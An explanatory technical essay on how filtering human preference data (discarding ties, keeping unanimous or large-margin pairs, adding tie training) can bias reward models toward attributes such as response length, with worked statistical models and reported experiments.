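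Discarding ties can therefore exaggerate how much better one response is, but neither model gives weight to an attribute that raters ignore. Such an attribute does not affect d, and d alone determines both the label and the chance of a tie. If raters ignore length, and length and quality are independent in the pool, they therefore remain independent in the kept set by the product rule for filters. Length then doesn't help the reward model predict the label, even if the model measures quality poorly. If longer responses were better on average in the pool, an imperfect reward model would use length whether or not the developer discarded the ties.

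### When length affects what counts as a tie

Suppose instead that raters respond to length as well as quality. In the normal model, let their margin be Q + 0.5L, and let them call a tie on the 20% of pairs where it is closest to zero. Discarding those pairs multiplies the variance of the margin by k = 1.245. The quality and length gaps then have a covariance of 0.4 × 0.245 ≈ 0.098 and a correlation of about 0.09.

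This correlation is weak, but the filter has a larger effect on how often the longer response is better. This rises from 50% of pairs in the pool to 59% of the kept pairs, because the shorter response is better in 88% of the discarded pairs.

The effect on a reward model depends on who labels the remaining pairs. Suppose a more careful judge labels them by quality alone, and the reward model measures quality with the same error as in the earlier calculations (variance 1). In a linear fit, one standard deviation of length would then have as much weight as 0.08 units of measured quality, whereas length would have no weight without the filter.

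If the raters who called the ties also label the remaining pairs, the reward model learns their preference for length whether or not the ties are discarded. In the same linear fit, discarding the ties raises the weights on length and measured quality by about 9% each, so a standard deviation of length still counts as much as a full unit of quality. The correlation of 0.09 is still present, but it does not make the model rely more on length relative to quality.

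### Training on ties

Ties can also be useful training data. In a pair with a clear winner, the responses usually differ in both quality and length, so either difference could explain the label. A tie between responses of equal quality but different lengths shows the effect of length alone.

Moya and colleagues built tie training on this idea. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, label the pairs at random, and include them in the ordinary training loss. If the model gives the longer response in a tie a higher score, the random label favours the shorter one half the time, and a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident correct one lowers it. The average loss is therefore lowest when the two scores are equal.

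In the simplest linear case, the size of the spurious weight after tie training, as a fraction of its original size, is at most

αV / (αV + (1 − α)T).

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, V is the variance of the gap in an irrelevant feature among those pairs, and T is the variance of that gap among the ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and T is five times V, the bound is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 0.32. Simulations with 8,000 training pairs closely matched the formula.

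The method also helped in the neural-network experiment, where the theory's assumptions did not hold. When the spurious correlation reversed, making a quarter of the training data ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70%.

For the language-model experiment, the researchers reused their invented hotels. In one version, they paired hotels of nearly equal value, gave one the most attractive irrelevant details and the other the least attractive, and labelled the pair at random. In the other version, the irrelevant details in ties followed the hotels' value, so the two hotels differed little in value or in details. Ties made up 30% of the training set in both versions. The table shows accuracy on new pairs.

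| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with large irrelevant differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| Ties with small irrelevant differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The two kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so data volume cannot explain the ten-point gap between them in the last column. Relatively few ties were enough to get much of the benefit. In a separate series of runs, raising the share of ties from zero to 10% improved accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.1% to 75.5%, and a share of 50% brought it to 86.4%.

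### Choosing which ties to add

In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues tested whether a few well-chosen ties could replace a larger random set. They first trained a model on the ordinary pairs. They then built each candidate tie by taking the winning response from an existing pair and changing only its irrelevant features. They selected the ties where the trained model's scores for the two versions differed most.

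A tie with m = 0 has no effect, because the model already scores the two versions equally. A large difference shows that the model relies heavily on something it should ignore. For linear models with normally distributed differences in the irrelevant features, the researchers prove that the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). This quantity grows with the absolute value of m, so choosing the largest differences is the best rule that uses only the scores, as long as the added ties have a small total weight. Another rule, which needs more computation, estimates how each tie would change the trained model. It gave similar results on most tasks, but the simple rule did better on one.

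The researchers tested the simple rule on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 candidate ties. One task was a harder version of the hotel problem. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with the safe one as the winner. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis that usually appeared more often in the safe response. Each tie in this task paired a safe response with the same response without its emojis.

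With 500 selected ties, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1% on hotels, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties and 30.5% with no ties. On the emoji task, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Selected ties also did better in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, where accuracy on hotels was 62.6% with 500 selected ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones.

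On the emoji task, training on all 2,000 ties as well reduced Llama's accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%, because emojis did help predict the winner in such pairs. There was no such loss on the hotel task.

When the researchers continued training an existing model instead of starting again from the base model, its accuracy on pairs without the correlation improved, but its scores became more sensitive to changes in the irrelevant features. A developer who wants to know whether a model still relies on an attribute should therefore change that attribute directly and compare the scores, instead of judging by accuracy alone.

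### Natural ties and constructed ties

The researchers constructed the ties in these experiments rather than collecting them from raters. They defined the value of each hotel option themselves, and in the emoji task they edited a single response. A developer who recovers discarded ties from a real dataset instead has pairs of different responses that someone judged equally good.

The normal model suggests that this difference matters. Take the set of pairs with far-apart scores, where one standard deviation of length counted as much as 0.24 units of measured quality. Suppose that the developer adds ties with random labels until they make up 30% of the training data. The same linear regression then gives these results:

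| Added ties | Effect of length, in units of measured quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Natural ties, ordinary length gaps | 0.25 |
| Natural ties, length gaps with five times the variance | 0.12 |
| Edited ties, ordinary length gaps | 0.18 |
| Edited ties, length gaps with five times the variance | 0.08 |
| Ties called by raters with margin Q + 0.5L | 0.38 |

Natural ties with ordinary length gaps do not help, even though their responses are equal in quality. The reward model measures quality with error, so its measurements can differ for two equally good responses. Random labels on such a pair therefore reduce the weight on measured quality as well as on length. An edited tie contains nearly the same text twice, so in this model the errors cancel and only the length differs. Natural ties become useful if the developer selects the ones with large length gaps.

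A serious objection to tie training, illustrated in the last row of the table, is that a judge who favours an attribute will mislabel ties. For example, a judge who favours length calls a tie between a long, weaker response and a short, better one. Adding that pair with a random label teaches the reward model that length compensates for lower quality, so tie training makes the problem worse.

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that developers can only estimate quality from imperfect human judgments or reward models. In their linear experiments, ties with slight differences in quality still reduced the spurious weights. However, those differences were unrelated to the irrelevant features, whereas in ties created by a biased judge, the response with more of the irrelevant features the judge favors is systematically lower in quality. Choosing natural ties by the size of m could make this problem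 worse, because a large score difference might mean that the judge missed a real difference in quality.

Edited ties avoid this problem, but the developer must know which attribute to edit and be able to change it without changing quality. For example, if readers prefer the longer of two versions, the pair is not a tie, and training on it as a tie suppresses that preference. The RRM method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues does not require the developer to name an attribute. It pairs two responses to other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. The theory behind tie training does not cover these pairs, because the responses generally differ in more than irrelevant features.

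### Discarding ties, modelling them or training both orders

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, discarding ties worked better than forcing a winner on them. They had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the one with the slightly higher score counted as the winner. They ran a similar test on summaries, using a trained model's scores to find the tied pairs. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made the translations and summaries worse in nearly every comparison. Labelling near-ties this way could also introduce bias, because any attribute that raises the metric's score could decide the winner.

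Chen and colleagues got better results by treating a tie as a separate outcome. They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, setting the parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time. They could then add the tied pairs without harming performance, and the trained models stayed closer to their starting point.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also found a benefit from the Rao-Kupper model. They used the ties that Llama and Qwen had identified in HH-RLHF to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The larger the share of ties in the training data, the more often its responses beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. When Llama identified the ties and Qwen judged the responses, their model won more than half the time once ties exceeded 20% of the data. It did slightly worse when Qwen identified the ties and Llama judged, perhaps because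 Qwen had identified too many.

Neither paper measured whether modelling ties reduces reliance on length or any other attribute. A tie model also treats the judge's ties as accurate, so it does not correct for a judge who favours length.

The remaining option is to include each tie twice, once with each response as the winner, and give each copy half the usual weight. This requires no change to the loss function. It has the same average effect as the random labels in tie training, without the risk that chance favours one attribute. The disadvantage is that it shrinks the reward differences that the model learns. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the size of this effect under the Rao-Kupper model, and a similar calculation gives it for Davidson's. If equally good responses tie half the time, a small reward difference changes by these factors:

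| Treatment of ties | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1 | 1.5 |
| Use the matching tie model | 1 | 1 |
| Train both orders, half weight each | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Datasets that never offered raters a tie option can show the same shrinkage. If raters choose at random when they see no difference, the labels have the same probabilities as in the last row. Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected for this by adding an offset to the DPO loss, which raised the test accuracy of a very small model on HH-RLHF from 53.3% to 60.4%. The correction relies on the choices being random. Raters forced to choose might instead pick the longer response, which would add to the labels a preference for length that the offset does not remove.

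## Keeping only pairs on which raters agree

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and train only on the pairs where the votes agree. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three people judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two votes out of three is only 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

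The purpose is to remove mistakes, and the rule does this well if raters want the same things and differ only by chance. If their tastes differ, it also removes many of the pairs that reveal the difference. (Some developers instead check whether a label agrees with a reward model, which is a separate filter with its own problems.)

### Three votes from like-minded raters

Requiring unanimity exaggerates a preference that raters share, as the earlier example with a 70% preference showed. If three raters each independently choose response A with probability p, the odds in favour of A among unanimous pairs are p³ / (1 − p)³. This is the cube of the odds for a single vote, so the log-odds triple, and a 60% preference becomes 77%.

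If single votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward difference of d, the kept labels follow the same formula with a difference of 3d. This triples the reward scale but does not change the relative weights of attributes. For example, when d = Q + 0.5L, the kept labels correspond to 3Q + 1.5L, so length still counts half as much as quality. In the normal model, when the reward model measures quality with error, the filter also does not change the ratio of the weights in a linear fit, because both the filter and the labels depend on the two gaps only through d.

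The stretching still matters in practice because developers who train a language model against a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Tripling every reward has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third, so the language model moves further toward everything the raters like, including length. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a loss function that corrects the scale by multiplying the reward difference by the number of raters inside the logistic function.

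A majority vote exaggerates preferences less than keeping only unanimous pairs does. With three raters, it turns a 60% preference into 65%, and the developer keeps every pair. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove that if all raters weigh the features in the same way and the features are normally distributed, a model fitted to majority labels learns the right relative weights, but their overall size grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters.

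As with discarding ties, this filter can create a false association if someone else labels the kept pairs. Suppose the raters like length, with d = Q + 0.5L, and a developer sends the unanimous pairs to an expert who judges quality alone. Raters agree more often when d is far from zero, so the filter tends to remove pairs with small margins. In the normal model, it keeps about 40% of the pairs and produces a correlation of about 0.165 between the quality and length gaps, nearly twice the 0.09 produced by discarding the closest fifth of pairs as ties. A linear fit that predicts quality would then assign 0.14 units of measured quality to each standard deviation of length.

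### Raters with opposite tastes

Now let the raters differ. All of them value quality, but half like length and the other half dislike it equally strongly. A rater who likes length chooses A with probability σ(Q + L), and one who dislikes it does so with probability σ(Q − L). The developer doesn't know who is who and picks three raters at random, so each vote goes to A with probability

p = ½[σ(Q + L) + σ(Q − L)].

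The chance that all three raters agree is p³ + (1 − p)³, which simplifies to 1 − 3p(1 − p). It is lowest, at 25%, when p is one half.

Consider a pair in which A is better by 1 unit. If the responses are equally long, both kinds of rater choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and the filter keeps the pair 41% of the time. If A is also longer by 2 units, raters who like length choose it with probability σ(3) = 0.953, but those who dislike length do so with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. The average is 0.611, and the filter keeps the pair only 29% of the time. Other gaps give the following chances of being kept:

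| Length gap | Quality gap of 1 | Quality gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 36% | 60% |
| 2 | 29% | 42% |
| 3 | 26% | 30% |

The filter removes many of the contrasts that raters dispute, including many pairs in which one response is clearly better and also much longer or shorter. A reward model needs such pairs to learn how people weigh length against quality.

This does not create a preference for length, because the filter treats longer and shorter responses alike.

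When raters' preferences are unevenly split, the filter makes the majority's preference more common in the data. Suppose two thirds of the raters like length and one third dislike it, and two responses are equally good but differ in length by 2 units. A single vote goes to the longer response 63% of the time, but among unanimous pairs of this kind, the longer response wins 83% of the time. This shift occurs even though no rater in the example has made an error that the filter could correct.

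The outcome also depends on how the developer chooses the raters. With one rater from each of the two camps, the log-odds among agreed pairs are (Q + L) + (Q − L) = 2Q, so length cancels. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if one rater of every type votes on each pair, the log-odds among unanimous pairs equal the sum of all the types' reward differences. Their corrected loss then recovers the average reward across types. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that fits a language model directly to such votes must ignore the disputed pairs to guarantee the right answer given enough data.

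This is probably the best theoretical argument for an agreement filter, but the filter still removes more pairs when the responses differ in length. In the two-camp example with a quality gap of 1, such a panel agrees on 61% of pairs with equal lengths and 29% of pairs with a length gap of 2. The developer also has to know every rater's type, which most datasets do not record.

Shirali and colleagues tested their corrected loss by relabelling HH-RLHF with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on one random vote per pair agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases. With unanimous labels and the corrected loss, agreement rose to 93.9%. For language models trained directly on the pairs, it rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until they matched, so they discarded no pairs. The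 experiment therefore measures the benefit of unanimous labels from a balanced panel, but not the harm done by a filter that discards pairs.

### Why raters disagree

How much these examples matter depends on whether real disagreements come from taste or from error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Diverging Preferences* (2025), using two datasets with several human judgements per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with votes from four raters. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those its developers left out of the release, and three to five raters scored each response.

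The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had reported either a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned likely causes. Some of their results were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
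|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages overlap. The samples are small, and the researchers assigned the causes by judgement and agreed only moderately with each other. Still, verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets. If the samples are representative, raters disagree about length in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

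The last row counts pairs in which a response contained a mistake, such as a false statement that some raters missed or took less seriously than others. These are the disagreements in which one side is most likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, although dissenting votes are usually treated as noise.

The finding that raters are often divided over length qualifies the common view that they favour long answers. A slight average preference for length can hide strong preferences on both sides, and which pairs an agreement filter keeps depends on that division as well as on the average.

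### The exclusion rule in HelpSteer2

The released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out many of the most disputed pairs (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Three raters scored the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points. The developers kept the three scores that agreed most. They then dropped a pair if those scores still differed by more than 2 points for either response, which removed about 10% of the samples. Including earlier quality checks, they excluded roughly half of all annotations.

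They worried that noisy scores would confuse a reward model about what deserves a high score. They also recognised that raters can differ because of taste. They chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data.

This rule is less strict than requiring unanimity. It measures how far apart the scores for a single response are, so it can drop a pair on which all raters prefer the same response and keep one on which they narrowly disagree. Since 24% of the full set diverges and the last step removed only about 10% of samples, more than half of the diverging pairs must have remained after that step, though some may have lost their dissenting score.

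A companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), applies a stricter version to direct comparisons. Raters chose a winner on a scale from −3 to 3 that had no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues again kept the three closest votes, and excluded the 10% of tasks where these spanned more than 2 points. They also excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. This discards some 2–1 majorities, because votes of 1, 1 and −1 have an average that rounds to zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the procedure to a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. They suggest that a large spread means the task was too subjective or that raters overlooked something important, but the filter cannot distinguish between the two.

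All three projects report higher agreement as evidence of quality. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, weighted Cohen's kappa (a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.489 to 0.878. But discarding disagreements raises this number whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate. Even if five people each chose between two responses by flipping a coin, at least three would choose the same one, so keeping the three closest votes would always produce perfect agreement.

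Zhang and colleagues published the individual annotations for both their datasets, including the pairs excluded from the HelpSteer2 release. Anyone can therefore check whether the excluded pairs have larger length gaps than the rest, as the divided-raters model predicts.

### Experiments with different levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early experiment on agreement filters in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used an existing collection of 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. From the comparisons that more than one person had judged, they drew four training sets of 2,000. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one followed the range of agreement in the original data, and one was random. For the first two, they also favoured comparisons with many votes.

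They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries for coherence (good organisation), consistency (factual agreement with the source), fluency (well-written sentences) and relevance (choice of important content). The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
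|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a range of agreement also produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons. A small language model trained against that reward model wrote the best summaries, as measured by word overlap with reference summaries. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such cases may learn superficial signs of quality.

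The results show that selecting comparisons by agreement can change which qualities a reward model tracks, and that training only on the most disputed comparisons works badly. They are much less informative about the usual filter, which keeps high-agreement comparisons. With the high-agreement set, correlations were 0.09 to 0.12 lower than with the random set on three qualities and 0.06 higher on consistency.

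Those differences are small compared with the gap between the random set and the set with a range of agreement, whose models had correlations with consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. Agreement cannot easily explain this gap, since the researchers note that its distribution was nearly the same in both sets. With only one model per set, differences of a few hundredths could come from the particular 2,000 comparisons chosen. The experiment also did not measure how the qualities were correlated within each training set, so it cannot show whether any change came from collider bias.

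Two experiments from 2026 found little benefit from filtering. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers collected three votes per pair on which response was more engaging, and trained reward models on the unanimous pairs alone, on all votes, or on one random vote per pair. They trained two kinds of model, one that scores responses separately and one that compares them directly. On unanimous test pairs, accuracy was:

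| Training data | Separate scoring | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these votes | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All votes | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random vote per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The three ways of using the votes give results that differ by less than one percentage point, even though this test favours the model trained on unanimous pairs. The unanimous set's cleaner labels may have made up for its smaller size. The developers caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

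Comparing sets of the same size avoids that ambiguity. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for models that classify social media posts as sexist or not. In each training pair, the majority label was the winner and the opposite label was the loser. Across five comparisons, sets chosen mainly for high agreement did no better than random sets of equal size.

With a budget of only 554 pairs, filtering could hurt performance. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.512 when trained only on unanimous posts and 0.543 when trained on random ones (on a scale where 1 is perfect classification). For a similar Qwen model, the difference was negligible. The harm to Llama disappeared when the researchers selected a subset with the same mix of agreement levels as the pool. This suggests that narrowing the mix caused the harm, which fits the idea that keeping only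 unanimous pairs leaves fewer examples of certain kinds. But the pairs contained two labels and no free-form responses, so the experiment did not test for effects on length or formatting.

Training only on evenly split posts lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.724 before training to 0.653. It did not harm the small Llama model, which scored 0.537 after training on 665 evenly split posts, higher than after training on 554 unanimous ones. For GPT-4o, as in the summary experiment, disputed examples were harmful when used alone but not when included in a mixed set.

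### Fewer errors or all the votes

The case for filtering is strongest when a question has a correct answer. If each of three raters independently gets it wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, but a unanimous verdict is wrong only 1.5% of the time. Requiring unanimity keeps 52% of the pairs. The calculation fails if the raters share a misconception, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

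Some evidence suggests that discussion can resolve disagreements. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers who judged the Reddit summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussion. Some of the original disagreements were presumably oversights, but people may also defer to a colleague without changing their own preference.

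Cheng and colleagues show when keeping every vote is better than using majority labels. If the fitted model correctly describes how raters vote, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m with all m votes per example, but only in proportion to 1/√m with majority labels. If the model is wrong, for instance because some raters are more erratic than others, the variance from using all votes stops falling as votes are added, while majority labels still improve at the slower rate. Majority labels are therefore more robust when a developer cannot model the raters well. The theory assumes that raters share the same priorities, so it does not cover people who want opposite things.

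Adding the dissenting votes to ordinary training does not solve that problem. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on all votes. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the majority-label model gave the preferred response an average win probability of 0.79 and the all-votes model gave it 0.67, as expected if majority labels stretch the scale. But both models also strongly favoured one response on many pairs that divided the raters. Accuracy was also no better with all votes (64.8%) than with majority labels (66.3%).

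They therefore built *distributional* reward models, which predict how opinions vary as well as which response people prefer. One version gives each response a mean reward and a variance. It uses these to calculate the probabilities that a rater will report a tie, a slight preference or a strong one, and is trained to match those probabilities to the actual votes. Another version predicts how many raters will give a response each score on the five-point scale.

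The researchers measured how often each model ranked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than another pair, where guessing would achieve 50%. The mean-and-variance model scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and the model that predicts scores reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. The mean-and-variance model also predicted preferences as accurately as the best of these. However, it detects disagreement only weakly, and it does not distinguish disagreements over taste from those that arise because some people missed an error.

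A simpler way to keep disputed pairs is to train on the share of votes each response received. *VPO* (2024) replaces the usual label with a Bayesian estimate of that share, so a narrow vote has less influence than a clear one. With a uniform prior, a 3–0 vote gives a target of 0.8 and a 2–1 vote gives 0.6. This keeps the contrasts that requiring unanimity makes rarer and avoids the threefold stretching, but it still combines opposing tastes into one number. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous votes are not enough, in general, to identify the response with the highest average reward, because the votes do not show how strongly each group feels.

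Agreement filters are more clearly useful for testing. In the chatbot experiment, training barely changed most models' accuracy on single random votes, but raised it by about 4 to 6 points on unanimous pairs. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive examples from general benchmarks that use an AI judge, because the judge picks a winner even when people are split. But a unanimous test set also contains few of the disputed contrasts, so a reward model that handles length badly could still score well on it. The developer could not tell from higher accuracy whether filtering had only reduced noise or had also introduced a bias.

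## Keeping only pairs with a large margin

A developer with only one vote per pair cannot filter by agreement, but can still look for clear winners by keeping only the pairs whose responses have very different ratings or scores. Some researchers train on as little as a tenth of the pool. This filter removes many labelling errors, but it can also make a reward model rely on length if the scores favour long responses and the labels do not.

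### Where margins come from

Some raters score each response separately, for example from 1 to 5. The margin is then the difference between two ratings, which can take only a few values. A reward model gives a finer measure, |r(A) − r(B)|. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, call this the explicit margin, to distinguish it from the *implicit* margin of a language model trained with DPO. For such a model, the implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is

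β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives the response and π_ref(y|x) is the probability before DPO training. The implicit margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses.

These sources often give conflicting margins for the same pair. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared them on UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative explicit one. But implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes were strongly correlated.

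Some filters use the absolute margin, which depends only on the responses. Others use a signed margin, the labeled winner's score minus the loser's, which also depends on the label and is negative when the loser scores higher.

A developer can also apply a margin rule while building the pairs. In two versions of UltraFeedback that Deng and colleagues used, a language model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest became the pair. This procedure discards no complete pairs, but it still selects for a large margin.

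### How the source changes the causal diagram

If raters judge only quality and the margin comes from their ratings, only the quality gap affects whether a pair is kept. Even a high margin threshold then creates no association between the quality gap and length.

If the margin comes from a scorer that favours longer responses, whether a pair is kept becomes a collider, even if the raters who label the pairs ignore length.

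If the scorer also supplies the labels, as in the datasets that Huang and colleagues used, a reward model learns the scorer's preference for length with or without a filter. The same happens when the raters who call ties also label the remaining pairs. A developer whose labels come from the scorer needs better labels, and relaxing the filter would not help.

With implicit rewards, length can also affect the reward directly, because the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens and a longer response contributes more terms. Whether this favours long responses depends on the signs of those terms. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of having more terms, but not a preference for length that the model has learned.

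### From a mild cut to a severe one

The normal model shows how much the results depend on the cut-off. The scorer's margin is again the absolute value of R = Q + 0.5L. Each rater judges quality alone, perceiving Q plus a random error of variance 1, and chooses the response that seems better. The correlations in this table come from the covariance formula, 0.4(k − 1), and the percentages come from numerical integration.

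| Pairs kept, by margin | k | Correlation of Q and L | Longer response is better | Effect of length | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| Top 80% | 1.24 | 0.09 | 59% | 0.08 | 78% |
| Top 50% | 1.86 | 0.24 | 71% | 0.18 | 84% |
| Top 32% | 2.53 | 0.36 | 77% | 0.24 | 88% |
| Top 10% | 4.39 | 0.54 | 84% | 0.31 | 95% |

The effect of length is again the number of units of measured quality equivalent to one standard deviation of length, and the reward model has the same measurement error as before. The mildest cut in the table amounts to discarding the closest fifth of pairs as ties.

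A moderate cut-off that keeps the top half of pairs by margin already produces more than half the length effect of keeping only the top tenth. As the cut-off becomes stricter, the effect approaches 0.4 but never exceeds it.

If the scorer also makes errors unrelated to length, with variance 1, the correlation in the top tenth falls from 0.54 to 0.41. Combining several scorers cancels some of these errors, but it can strengthen the correlation if the scorers all favour length. Averaging two such scorers with independent errors raises the correlation from 0.41 to 0.46. If the second scorer ignores length, averaging lowers the correlation to 0.29.

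The same formula applies to choosing the best and worst of five responses, because that choice also depends only on the scores. For normally distributed scores, k is about 3.1, which gives a correlation of 0.43 between the quality and length gaps. That correlation is stronger than the one from keeping the top third of random pairs.

### What the filter gains in label accuracy

The last column of the table shows the benefit of a large-margin filter. Raters make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, which tend to have small margins.

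Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found the same pattern in real data. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to calculate margins, and had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. This difference probably overstates the gain in accuracy somewhat, because the reward model was trained on the same labels and may have fitted some of their errors. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward model's preferences.

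Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for large margins, but it does not show that the smallest margins are the most harmful. They compare the training loss computed from one recorded label per pair with the loss computed from the true probability of each label. Their formula for the average squared difference multiplies two averages as if they were unrelated, although both depend on the margin. For a single pair with margin m, their definitions give a squared difference of (m × σ(−m))², which is zero when m = 0, peaks near m = 1.3 and then falls.

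Deng and colleagues show that random label errors shrink a reward model's learned weights towards zero. Selecting pairs with large margins has the opposite effect, partly because the errors in those pairs tend to favour the winner, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. The two effects can offset each other.

This argument assumes that the scorer's error is noise unrelated to the responses. If part of the error is a preference for longer responses, selecting for large margins favours pairs in which the winner is longer, which is the collider effect. The filter then inflates the weight on length along with the other weights.

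A developer who applies a margin filter may therefore be replacing random labelling mistakes with a length bonus. In the normal model, random labelling mistakes make the fit less precise and shrink the weight on quality, but they give no weight to length. A larger pool would restore the lost precision but would not remove a length bonus.

The scorer can also give the worse response a much higher score. Huang and colleagues describe a pair in which a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The implicit reward from the language model they were about to train was 5.5 points higher for the correct answer. A filter that keeps pairs with a large reward-model margin would keep this pair and its wrong label.

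The proposed solution is to subtract the current model's absolute implicit margin from the absolute explicit margin and keep the pairs with the highest result. The pair with the wrong answer scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. In tests with two language models, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure gave better results than training on pairs selected by either margin alone.

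However, the measure favours pairs whose two responses get different scores from the scorer but similar ones from the current model, and the difference might come from length. If the current model rated quality perfectly and gave both responses the same rating, they would be equal in quality. A scorer of the form Q + 0.5L could then produce a large margin only through length, so the longer response would have the higher score in every such pair. Huang and colleagues showed that GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often under their measure than under a version with signed margins, but that comparison does not test for length.

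### Easy pairs or hard pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pairs with large margins. They often call these pairs easy and pairs with small margins hard, and experiments have supported keeping each kind.

Lin and colleagues provide some of the evidence for training on easy pairs. They kept between 40% and 100% of their HH-RLHF training pairs, starting with the largest absolute margins, and compared each subset with a random one of the same size. They trained a reward model on each subset, trained a language model against it, and had GPT-4 compare the language model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows the best result for each method.

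| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Choosing the best of several subset sizes after testing inflates the results for both large-margin and random subsets, but the large-margin subsets performed better at nearly every size. Performance generally fell when the researchers kept less than 50% or 60% of the pairs, which they suggest is because the remaining preferences were too simple. When they kept the pairs with the smallest margins instead, the reward models' accuracy dropped below 50%.

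Reward models trained on large-margin and random subsets had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The large-margin models gave the labelled winner a higher probability on average, so the filter had mainly stretched the reward scale. As with unanimous votes, a stretched scale can make a language model move further towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

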